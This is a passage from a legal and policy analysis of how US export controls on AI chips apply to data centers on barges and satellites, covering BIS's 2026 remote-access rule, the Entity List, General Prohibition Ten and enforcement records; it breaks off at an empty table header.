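Even in the better case, the Luxembourg company couldn't let its parent operate the satellite. Giving control to someone in Beijing would be a reexport by the Luxembourg company, and BIS refuses licences for that. If the American seller knew of the plan, it would be liable too. The 2013 satellite law adds a wider prohibition that also covers anyone acting for a person in China.

One such company is the Luxembourg subsidiary of the Chinese satellite company Spacety. In January 2023 the US Treasury placed financial sanctions on both companies over radar images of Ukraine provided for the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The sanctions bar Americans from selling a satellite to either company, even if the sale would not count as an export under the EAR. But Treasury imposes such sanctions on particular companies, and most Chinese-owned firms in Europe are not on the list.

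### Global IP and the meaning of control

The hardest word in section 734.13(a)(3) is "control". A dispute over a Boeing satellite in 2018 shows why.

Global IP, a Los Angeles start-up, had ordered a communications satellite from Boeing to provide internet access in Africa. In December 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that about $200 million for the project had come from China Orient Asset Management, a Chinese state-owned financial company, through a company in the British Virgin Islands. Global IP's two founders had resigned and gone to court, alleging that the Chinese backers were interfering in the project. Boeing cancelled the order within days of the report, citing non-payment rather than export controls.

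On paper, an American manufacturer was selling a satellite to an American company. If the buyer's nationality were all that mattered, the sale was not an export. But the founders alleged that the company's funders had gained control of it, and so would have controlled the satellite too.

"Control" could mean at least two things: the ability to send commands to the spacecraft, or the power to direct the company that sends them. The list in section 734.13(a)(3) slightly favours the first meaning, since it refers to control of a spacecraft, not of a company. BIS also used the phrase "operational control" in 2014. Under the first meaning, Global IP would have kept control as long as its own staff in Los Angeles ran the satellite. The second meaning fits the purpose better, because a lender that can replace the chief executive can influence how the satellite is used without being able to send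 commands itself.

The EAR's rules on foreign boycotts include a test for when one company controls another. The test presumes control if, for instance, a company holds more than half the voting shares, holds at least a quarter when nobody else holds as much, or can appoint most of the board. BIS has not adopted this test for spacecraft, but a seller could sensibly start with it. It would miss the most difficult arrangement, a loan that gives the lender no shares until the borrower defaults. The lender may have great influence long before then, and a default could give it the company without changing the satellite's registered owner.

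Because Boeing cancelled, BIS never had to say publicly whether Chinese money amounted to Chinese control. The question would be even harder for a satellite full of GPUs, because a backer might need only a login to use the satellite for its own purposes. With a communications satellite, the backer would have to influence where the beams point and who gets the capacity.

### Subsidiaries of Chinese companies

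The headquarters test avoids some of these difficulties because a seller of AI chips has to find out where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, not who gives the orders. The Luxembourg company with its own engineers would fail this test if it tried to buy H100s for delivery in Luxembourg.

For a year, however, exporters could not be sure that the test still applied to the most powerful chips. In November 2023 BIS had put it in section 744.23, among the rules on end users and end uses. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 moved the requirement for chips in paragraph 3A090.a to section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule's new requirements. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that companies then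 wondered whether the older control had been suspended too. The test clearly still applied to the weaker chips in paragraph .b, because the requirement for them had stayed in section 744.23.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that it was still enforcing the test. It explained that the requirement for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its non-enforcement policy covered only chips for other companies. On 17 June, BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

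Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, reported that trade lawyers saw the guidance more as a clarification than a new restriction, while China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began circulating in Washington on 29 May. US officials then argued over whether their own policy had allowed Chinese companies' subsidiaries in Malaysia and Singapore to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences.

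BIS has the better legal argument. It had promised not to enforce new requirements, and this one was over a year old when the Diffusion Rule appeared. But BIS caused the confusion, because an exporter who looked up the rule for an H100 in the summer of 2025 found it only in the section that BIS had said it was largely ignoring. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had just concluded that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that the non-enforcement policy required.

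The argument is hard to make after the November 2026 rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security describes the test as an existing requirement. The meaning of "ultimate parent company" is still unsettled. Baker McKenzie points out that exporters have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one, and that the May guidance uses the plural at one point without explaining it. For example, a Norwegian shipowner and a Chinese cloud company might each own half of the company that runs a barge. The barge fails the test if both owners count as ultimate parents, but if only one can count, someone has to decide which one it is.

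For chips already on a barge or a satellite, the test's main weakness is that it applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It would therefore not cover the sale of the satellite to the Luxembourg company or a handover to a Chinese charterer on the high seas, though both would easily fail it if it did.

### The Entity List and the 50 percent rule

The Entity List has the same limit. It requires a licence when a listed company is the buyer, a consignee or the end user in an export, reexport or in-country transfer. If a listed company charters a barge in Busan and takes over its servers, the transfer needs a licence because the end user is listed, even though South Korea is on none of the country lists. A listed company that only lends the operator money is not one of these parties.

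A subsidiary that is a separate company is not listed just because its parent is. BIS tried to change this on 30 September 2025 with its affiliates rule, usually called the 50 percent rule. The rule extends the restrictions on listed companies to any company that they own at least half of, directly or indirectly. It adds together the stakes of different listed companies, so a barge operator owned 30 percent by one and 25 percent by another would be treated as if it were listed.

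The rule was in force for about six weeks. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade truce between the United States and China. According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) presents the two extra months as more time for the truce, so the rule's future depends at least partly on trade talks between the two countries.

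The suspension of the 50 percent rule matters less for AI chips than for most goods, because the headquarters test already covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies, whether or not they are on the Entity List. It matters more for the rest of a satellite, because the headquarters test covers only AI chips and products classified with them. While the rule is suspended, the Entity List restrictions don't apply to a listed Chinese group's British subsidiary buying American radiators or batteries for a spacecraft, unless BIS has listed the subsidiary by name.

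### Supercomputers

Section 744.23 requires a licence for certain chips and computers if the exporter knows they are for a supercomputer in, or bound for, a D:5 country or Macau. The requirement covers many chips and computers that are too weak to count as controlled AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security updated this control in the October 2023 rule that also introduced the headquarters test.

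The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres, or a cube with sides of 10.6 metres). Nvidia advertises up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second for the H100, so about 1,500 of them within that volume would qualify, but a barge with 1,000 would not.

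The control depends on where the machine is, so it does not cover a Chinese company's supercomputer on a barge on the high seas unless the barge sails for Hainan. A single satellite with 72 GPUs is far too slow to count as a supercomputer. A cluster of satellites could have enough computing power, but one that stretched over a kilometre, as Google's planned cluster would, could hardly fit within the volume limit.

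### Unlawful moves and the aircraft flown to Russia

A reexport or transfer that breaks the rules can also create liability for people who had no part in it. General Prohibition Ten, in part 736 of the EAR, forbids anyone, American or foreign, to deal in an item subject to the EAR while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The prohibited dealings include buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting, using and servicing the item.

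BIS used this provision on a large scale in 2022. After Russia invaded Ukraine that February, the United States began requiring licences for civil aircraft and aircraft parts going to Russia. Russian airlines were flying hundreds of Western-built planes, many leased from companies in Ireland and elsewhere. The airlines had obtained the planes lawfully, but flying an American-built Boeing home from Istanbul now required a licence, because moving the plane from one foreign country to another was a reexport.

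On 18 March 2022 BIS published a list of 100 aircraft that had apparently flown to Russia in violation of the new controls. Ninety-nine were Boeings and the other was a Gulfstream linked to the oligarch Roman Abramovich. BIS warned that anyone who refuelled or repaired the aircraft, or supplied parts for them, could be violating General Prohibition Ten. The list identified each plane, which also made it much harder for a fuel company to deny knowing about the violation. By August the list had grown to more than 180 aircraft, including Airbus planes, which BIS added because American parts made up more than a quarter of their value.

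The warning had some effect abroad. In early 2023 the Turkish ground-handling company Havaş told Russian airlines that it might stop servicing their American-made planes. The warning had much less effect inside Russia, where the airlines kept flying the planes on domestic routes and got parts through other countries.

A barge is in some ways an easier target. Suppose it takes H100s from South Korea to Malaysia without the necessary licence and then returns to the high seas. BIS could publish its name and registration number, and after that a repair yard in Busan that worked on the servers, or an American customer who rented them, would be taking a serious risk. Refuelling is less clear than it was for the planes, because the controlled item there was the aircraft itself, while on the barge it is the servers. A company selling fuel for the barge's generator could argue that it is servicing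 the barge and not the servers, although the servers can't run without the power.

General Prohibition Ten does not, however, close a gap in the definitions. If a new charter on the high seas is not a transfer, signing it does not break the rules, and sending the chips to a repair yard or a new customer afterwards does not breach General Prohibition Ten. The prohibition applied to the Russian aircraft because each had made a journey that counted as a reexport.

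The provision also explains an odd paragraph in the May 2026 guidance. If Chinese subsidiaries had bought chips without the licences they needed, anyone who knew about it would have had to stop using or servicing them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) therefore told "bona fide operators" of data centers, a term it did not define, that until further notice the guidance did not require them to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing such chips. The list does not include moving the chips to another country. An operator with such chips on a barge could keep running them where they were, but should ask BIS before moving the barge to another country.

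The comparison with aircraft is closer for satellites in one respect, because the satellite itself is a controlled item. If an American-built satellite passed unlawfully into Chinese control, a foreign ground station that knew this and relayed its commands could be helping to use or service it. But a satellite never has to land at a foreign airport, as a plane flying abroad does, so a Chinese owner with its own ground stations could run it for as long as the hardware lasts. This would be much like the Russian airlines running their planes at home, except that the owner wouldn't have to find spare parts.

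## Renting computing power from chips at sea or in orbit

A customer that rents computing power never takes possession of the chips. It sends programs and data over a network to the operator's chips, which run the programs and return the results. A customer in Shanghai can train an AI model in much the same way on chips in Malaysia, on a barge or on a satellite, although radio links limit how much data a satellite can receive.

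### Why renting was not an export

The EAR control goods, software and technology. In a January 2009 advisory opinion on cloud computing, BIS concluded that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR. A provider that only lets customers use its computers does not send them any goods, software or technology. If a customer uploads controlled technology to a server abroad, the upload may be an export, but the customer is the exporter.

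BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Chinese companies could therefore rent chips they were not allowed to buy. In 2024 the news site The Information reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. In November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data center in Jakarta that was to serve INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. The Indonesian buyer needed no licence at the time, and the deal appears to have been lawful.

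### AsiaSat's satellites

Satellite operators rented out capacity long before anyone put a GPU in orbit. AsiaSat, a Hong Kong company, leases capacity on communications satellites, most of them American-built. For several years its main owners were CITIC, a Chinese state-owned group, and the American investment firm Carlyle. In April 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had used AsiaSat's capacity for police communications during unrest in Tibet and Xinjiang, for military links in the South China Sea and for state broadcasting.

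The Chinese police and army could not have bought these satellites, because Congress had banned such sales. But American manufacturers could get permission to sell to AsiaSat, since US rules treated Hong Kong separately from mainland China until 2020. Once a satellite was in orbit, the United States did not control who used its bandwidth.

As with AsiaSat, the lawful owner of a computing satellite could rent it to a customer who could not have bought it. Such rentals may matter more with GPUs. AsiaSat mostly gave China extra capacity, since China builds and launches its own communications satellites, but China finds it much harder to replace Nvidia's best chips.

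### The May 2025 guidance on training AI models

BIS first addressed the renting of AI chips through its existing controls on weapons and military intelligence. On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it published a policy statement on training AI models for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. BIS warned that a licence might be necessary in three situations:

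- Someone supplies advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for such a company.
- A cloud provider that already has the chips starts using them for this purpose.
- An American supports the training, for instance by working on it under a contract.

In all three cases, the requirement depended on knowing that the model was for weapons of mass destruction or for military intelligence. A cloud provider that trained a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer did not need a license.

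The control on American support matters most for satellites, because it doesn't depend on an export. If an American operator learns that a Chinese customer is using its satellite to train a model for China's military intelligence service, the operator needs BIS's permission to continue, even if it bought the chips in Texas and launched them from Florida. But few customers would reveal such a purpose.

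BIS also used individual licences to restrict remote access. Morgan Lewis observes that the administration was applying many of the AI Diffusion Rule's customer checks to particular countries and cases. Under the January 2026 policy for chips going to China (Federal Register, 2026), the recipient must screen its customers and keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

### What the remote-access rule requires

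The rule of 19 November 2026 also covers commercial customers. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026), the agency's announcement, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says he has never seen another BIS rule that BIS did not write.

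BIS did not redefine renting as an export. The new section 744.24 of the EAR instead requires a licence for moving chips to, or transferring them within, data centers that rent to certain customers. A supplier needs a licence when all of the following are true:

1. The item is a controlled AI chip or a product containing one.
2. The supplier is making an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.
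3. The supplier knows that the item is for a data center that will provide access to a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there.
4. The access amounts to more than 12 million TPP.
5. The customer is not using the computing power for a commercial recommender system.

According to Morrison Foerster, the first condition covers the chips in entry 3A090, the computers in entry 4A090 and the related .z items, along with associated software and technology. It does not cover high-bandwidth memory shipped separately.

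Because of the second condition, this rule applies to the supply of chips, even though its purpose is to control how people use them. A Norwegian company does not need a licence just to sign a contract with a customer in Beijing, but its supplier needs one to deliver the servers. The company may also need one if it later uses servers it already has to fulfil such a contract.

The third condition covers what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls "direct or indirect" access. If the Norwegian company rents 1,000 H100s to a reseller in Dubai, and the reseller rents them to a Chinese company, the chips are still for a covered use. The supplier must know this or be aware of a high probability of it. BIS expects suppliers and data centers to check who owns their customers.

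The exception for recommender systems covers software that chooses which videos or products to show people. BIS considers this software less of a threat to national security. A Chinese online retailer could therefore use 5,000 H100s on a barge to rank its products. The same chips could train a language model the next day, but the exception would no longer apply.

BIS considers licence applications case by case. Since January it has done so even for H100s shipped to China, so a company that wants to rent out H100s on a barge to a Chinese customer has some chance of getting a licence.

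### Whether a barge or a satellite is a data center

The Bureau of Industry and Security applies the rule to data centers "wherever located", based on whether their customers are from countries under an arms embargo. A data center in Norway is covered if it rents enough computing power to a Chinese company. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) wrongly describes the rule as covering data centers located in the embargoed countries.

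BIS's summary of the rule does not define "data center" or mention ships or spacecraft. In ordinary usage, a data center is a place that houses many servers with their power and cooling. A barge with 1,000 GPUs easily fits this description, and "wherever located" is broad enough to include the high seas.

It is less clear that a satellite counts as a data center. A communications satellite with one small processor clearly does not, and a lawyer could argue that even a large computing satellite is a spacecraft that happens to carry servers. But companies have made that argument harder to make by marketing their satellites as orbital data centers. SpaceX used the term in its application to the FCC, and it would have trouble persuading BIS or a court that the same satellites are something else.

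BIS uses narrower words elsewhere. It refers to "overseas" data centers in the summary, "foreign" ones in the background section and those in third countries in the announcement. These words suggest that BIS had in mind buildings in places like Malaysia. They probably do not exclude a Norwegian barge, which is foreign in any ordinary sense, but an American company's satellite is harder to call foreign.

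### How many chips reach the threshold

H100s have a TPP of 15,832 each, so it takes 758 of them to exceed the threshold. That many chips fit in 95 eight-chip servers and draw about a megawatt.

This is enough for serious work. Running for a year at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, 757 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under half of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Training newer frontier models takes far more.

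TPP measures speed rather than total work, so it doesn't account for how long the chips are used. As Morrison Foerster describes the threshold, a Chinese company could use 757 H100s continuously for years without triggering the requirement, but using 758 for a single afternoon might trigger it.

| Computing power offered to Chinese customers | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One H100, as on Starcloud's satellite | 15,832 | 0.1% |
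| Eight H100s | 126,656 | 1% |
| 72 Rubin GPUs, as on one planned SpaceX satellite | about 10.1 million | 84% |
| 758 H100s | 12,000,656 | just over 100% |
| 2,300 Blackwell chips, as in Jakarta | about 92 million | 767% |

The figure for SpaceX is uncertain. Nvidia advertises that a Rubin GPU performs 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second in training, which gives a TPP of 140,000. It advertises 50,000 trillion for running finished models, a rate the GPU reaches partly by compressing data in the chip. TPP excludes some shortcuts of this kind, but if BIS counted the higher rate, 72 GPUs would have a TPP of 14.4 million, and a single satellite would exceed the threshold. The space version of the GPU may also run at a different speed from the land version.

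It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of them together. BIS's background section refers to access for "an entity", while its summary refers to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s on the same barge, neither exceeds the 12 million TPP limit alone, but their combined total is 12.7 million. Since BIS calls the threshold an "aggregate", a careful operator would count both companies' chips together.

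The threshold depends on what the data center provides, not on the size of a shipment. Delivering a single replacement chip to a barge with 800 H100s rented to a Chinese company would require a licence if the delivery counted as an export, a reexport or a transfer.

### Linked satellites and barges

An operator can't always stay below the threshold by spreading its chips over many sites. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the access at "linked data centers", facilities whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The links can be digital, so the sites don't have to be close together.

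A constellation of satellites with laser links could easily meet this description. In Google's planned cluster, 81 satellites would work together as one computer. The chip that Google tested for the project has a TPP of 14,688. With ten of these chips on each satellite, the cluster would have 11.9 million TPP, slightly below the threshold, and with eleven it would have 13.1 million, above it. Two linked SpaceX satellites with 72 Rubin GPUs each would be well above the threshold, whichever of Nvidia's figures counts.

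A laser link does not by itself make two satellites one data center. If the link only relays customers' messages and each satellite runs its own programs, the satellites are not sharing computing resources. They come closer to being one data center if software on the ground assigns each request to whichever satellite is free, because that balances the workload. The same reasoning applies to Panthalassa's floats, which would each answer requests separately but might take them from a common queue.

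Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they offer to Chinese customers. An operator with three barges could reserve one for them and keep it off the shared network. It could perhaps even rent Chinese customers 757 H100s on each barge, as long as the barges were not linked. But a customer who rented all 2,271 chips might connect them with its own software and train one model across all three barges. The operator would then have trouble arguing that the barges were separate, particularly if it knew what the customer was doing.

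### Small amounts of American content

The *de minimis* threshold does not help a company that knows a covered chip will be put to a prohibited use. According to Morrison Foerster, the chip still requires a licence even after it is built into a foreign product.

The remote-access rule can require a licence for a foreign satellite even when the chips are a small part of its value. Suppose a German company puts eight H100s in each of 100 satellites, links the satellites by laser and plans to rent the constellation to a Chinese company. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of 12.7 million, which is above the rule's threshold. The American distributor therefore needs a licence to send the chips to Munich, and the German company needs one to send the finished satellites to New Zealand for launch, even though the chips are 1.2 per cent of each satellite's value. If the satellites were not linked,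 each would have only about 1 per cent of the threshold TPP, and the rule would not require a licence for any of them.

BIS normally classifies a finished satellite under entry 9A515, even if it contains H100s, and Morrison Foerster do not list that entry as covered. If an American company ships a finished American-built satellite to New Zealand, it could therefore argue that it is exporting a spacecraft and not a controlled AI chip. BIS could reply that it would make little sense to let an American product shield a chip from the controls when a foreign product cannot. Even if the company's argument succeeded, the licence requirements for the satellite itself would still apply.

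### Customers who arrive after delivery

A data center may have no Chinese customers when it receives its chips but gain some later. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, if a data center abroad starts providing significant computing power to a covered company, "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" needs a licence.

On land, this fits the existing definition of an in-country transfer, because when a data center in Norway starts serving a large Chinese customer, the end use of its chips changes within Norway. Morrison Foerster adds that this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale.

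On the high seas, BIS's explanation conflicts with the definition of an in-country transfer. The explanation covers any owner or operator of an overseas data center, and a Norwegian barge is arguably such a data center. But if the customer starts renting computing power while the barge is in the mid-Pacific, the change of use does not happen within any country, so it isn't an in-country transfer. BIS's explanation is meant to help readers understand the rule, and a court would normally give priority to the regulation's own terms. The 2018 Act under which BIS wrote the rule also defines an in-country transfer as a change within the same foreign country, so BIS could not simply extend the term to the high seas.

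The operator would be safe only until it needed new hardware, because the next supplier would probably know about the Chinese customer. The operator would also have a problem if the barge entered a foreign harbour and continued the service there, since BIS could argue that the use had changed within that country.

### Services that already existed

Some data centers were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule appeared. BIS gave them until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

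The wording is unusual, because a licence normally authorises a shipment or a transfer, and these data centers already have their chips. BIS threatens their supply of new chips, which is serious for any data center that hopes to grow, but it doesn't say that continuing would itself be a violation. Operators in orbit are unlikely to be affected, since the only H100 known to have flown there has about a thousandth of the computing power in question.

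BIS also made statements about whether past arrangements of this kind were lawful. Morrison Foerster calls those statements significant but contestable. The dispute matters because, under General Prohibition Ten, a data center operator that thought it had bought its chips lawfully could need permission to keep running them.

BIS's best argument against past arrangements would probably rest on the headquarters test, which covers chips that are "for" a Chinese company. If a cloud provider in Malaysia bought 2,000 chips to fill one Chinese customer's order, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer. The provider could reply that BIS had treated renting as outside the EAR for 17 years, and would not have needed a new rule if the old one already applied. This reply is strong for an ordinary cloud service with many customers, but weaker if the customer chose the hardware, paid for it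 in advance and was its only user.

The May 2026 guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets operators who acted in good faith keep using such chips, but BIS can withdraw it.

### A satellite launched from the United States

Suppose an American company buys 1,440 Rubin GPUs from Nvidia, builds 20 satellites in Texas and launches them from Florida. It links the satellites by laser and rents all their computing power to an AI company in Shanghai. The constellation has about 200 million TPP, nearly 17 times the threshold. The customer would clearly be covered if the chips were in Norway.

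The remote-access rule still probably does not apply. The chips are bought and installed in the United States, and the launch is not an export, a reexport or a transfer. According to BIS's opinions, renting is not an export either. If the company finds its Chinese customer only after launch, the end use changes, but not within a foreign country. None of these steps requires a licence under section 744.24.

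BIS could answer that it wrote "wherever located" to cover every possible site, and that it expressly said an operator needs a licence when it starts serving a covered customer. The launch exclusion covers only the launch, so it does not shield a company from controls on what happens in orbit. It would also be strange if a Chinese company could rent 1,440 GPUs above Norway but not in Norway. This is a reasonable argument about the rule's purpose, but "wherever located" describes the data center and does not remove the requirement that an export, reexport or in-country transfer take place.

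The company's best reply is to compare the satellite to a data center in Texas. The remote-access rule doesn't stop a Chinese company from renting chips there, because the chips have not left the country and BIS's summary covers only data centers overseas. The US government can order an American operator to hand over its records or cut off a customer, whether the servers are in Texas or in orbit. On this view, treating the two alike is consistent and not a loophole. The comparison supports the literal reading of the rule, but it does not show that BIS considered satellites and decided to leave them out.

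Export controls restrict a foreign barge more than the American satellite, because a supplier that knows the barge has a large Chinese customer needs a licence before shipping the servers from Los Angeles.

| Where the chips are | What could require a licence | Does the rule apply to renting above the threshold? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Nothing | No | BIS's text covers data centers overseas |
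| Norway | Delivery, or a later change of use | Yes | BIS's text |
| Norwegian barge on the high seas, supplied from Los Angeles | Delivery | Yes, if the supplier knows of the customer | BIS's text, if a barge counts as a data center |
| The same barge, with a customer who arrives later | Perhaps the change of use | Probably not until the next delivery | Inference; BIS's explanation points the other way |
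| German satellites with chips from Los Angeles | Delivery to Germany and shipment to the launch site | Yes, if the supplier knows of the customer | BIS's text, if the satellites count as linked data centers |
| American satellites launched from Florida | Nothing | Probably not | Inference from the definitions and the launch exclusion |

The most troubling case combines this gap with the gap for satellite sales. A company in Abu Dhabi could buy several American-built computing satellites, have them launched from Florida and rent them to the company in Shanghai. None of these steps would be an export. Unlike an American operator, the buyer has no staff or offices that the US government can easily reach.

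The plan would still carry risks for everyone involved. The manufacturer may need licences for the ground station and for technology it shares with the buyer, and BIS can refuse them if it learns about the customer in Shanghai. If the Chinese company also gained control of the satellites, the handover would be an export to China, regardless of how many chips were on board. An ordinary rental contract probably doesn't give the customer that control, since running programs on a satellite's GPUs is different from steering it. The distinction would be less clear if one customer rented a whole satellite for its entire life and decided how the operator used the satellite's power and antennas.

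BIS could try to close the gap by defining a long rental of a satellite as a transfer of control. A general control on renting computing power from American satellites would be harder to base on the 2018 Act. The Act gives the government power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers, and over American support for certain weapons and for foreign military and intelligence services, but not over commercial GPU rental.

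### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering a bill to fill this gap in the 2018 Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would add remote access to the activities that the Commerce Department can control. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* defines this to include a foreign person's access to "an item subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" through a network connection such as the internet. According to BillTrack50's summary, the foreign person must also be in a different location from the item, and the access must pose a serious risk to national security. The definition covers both negligent and deliberate access.

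The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the Senate sent it to its Banking Committee. A companion bill had been before the same committee since December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists two Republican sponsors, McCormick and Cotton, and two Democratic sponsors, Wyden and Coons. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless the Senate acts quickly or Congress adds the text to another law.

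In *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025), the sponsors point out that the 2018 Act does not explicitly address remote access, which helps a company that wants to argue that existing law does not cover renting. Their statement is only weak evidence of what the Act means, since courts give little weight to later legislators' views of an earlier law. It does help explain why the November rule controls deliveries of chips to data centers and not the rental contracts.

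The bill would largely settle whether the government has the power to control access to chips on satellites. Its definition does not require a shipment, a border or a foreign country. A user in Shanghai who logs in to an American satellite is using a network to reach a chip somewhere else. The launch exclusion would not matter, because the government would be controlling that access and not an export. The bill would apply in the same way to chips on a barge on the high seas or in a data center in Texas.

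But it would not require a licence by itself. BIS would still have to write a rule that covered American satellites, and it might leave them out, as it has left out data centers on American soil. It would also have to decide how to treat American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A company incorporated in the United States is generally not a foreign person under export rules, so a subsidiary in California could rent the satellite without any foreign person logging in. BIS would then have to find out whether the subsidiary was using the GPUs itself or passing the results to its parent in China.

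## Checking and enforcing the rules on ships and satellites

BIS can enforce its rules only if it knows where chips have gone and who is using them. Its record is mixed even on land, where officials can usually visit a building and count the servers.

### End-use checks on land

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks whether a foreign buyer is using goods as promised by sending an officer to visit the buyer and ask to see them. The officer rates this "end-use check" favourable, unfavourable or unverified. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* counts 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, covering all kinds of controlled goods. All but 54 took place after the goods had shipped.

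Export control officers, who work from American embassies and consulates, carried out about 88 per cent of these checks. Axios (2025) reported that there were only 12 of them in June 2025, which works out at two or three checks per officer every week. At that pace, a trip of several days to one barge in the Atlantic would replace several visits on land.

The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) found that officers check less than 1 per cent of exported items each year. Staff chose what to check by searching millions of shipping records by hand, and they used different methods. The audit also covered 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in 2022 and 2023. Officers rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable. They could not complete the other 94, for example because a company refused to cooperate or could not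 be found.

BIS has since grown. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who heads the bureau, told Congress in July that it had 25 enforcement officials overseas and asked for money to raise that to 65. He also wanted to expand the whole enforcement unit from 299 positions to 669 because its staff had more leads than they could handle. Critics blame management as well as a lack of money. In a letter that month, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025 (Senate Banking Committee, 2026).

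### How many chips smugglers have moved

The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had taken in chips with computing power equal to 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's total. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

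Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled. In the first, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say were smuggled, equal to almost 300,000 H100s, then adjusted the figure down for false or exaggerated allegations and up for undiscovered smuggling. The median was about 530,000. In the second, it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each seems to sell, and the median was about 700,000.

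The two results are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about how much diversion goes undetected. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators find 80 per cent, the total is much lower.

None of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists involves a data center at sea or in orbit. So far smugglers have had easier options, such as ordering servers through a company in Southeast Asia.

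### Three recent cases

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the company buying the servers could not have stored or used that many. BIS had stopped shipments to that company well before the charges became public.

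Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought Nvidia chips for data centers in the region. BIS began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, according to a statement by the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026). In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June they visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

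BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the listing refers to a significant risk of diversion but does not say that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

Singapore has brought a separate case under its own law. Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reported in July that prosecutors had charged four companies over false statements about servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers had gone to Singapore and then Malaysia. The authorities also seized S$56 million in assets. In November prosecutors charged a fifth individual, a company director, with 41 offences involving 917 servers, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026).

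The evidence against Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed came largely from comparing how many servers a company bought with how many its buildings held or could hold. Sales records exist wherever the chips go, but counting servers is harder on a barge and impossible on a satellite. There is also no local police force in the mid-Pacific or in orbit.

### Control points on land, at sea and in orbit

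| Stage | Foreign data center on land | Barge on the high seas | Satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
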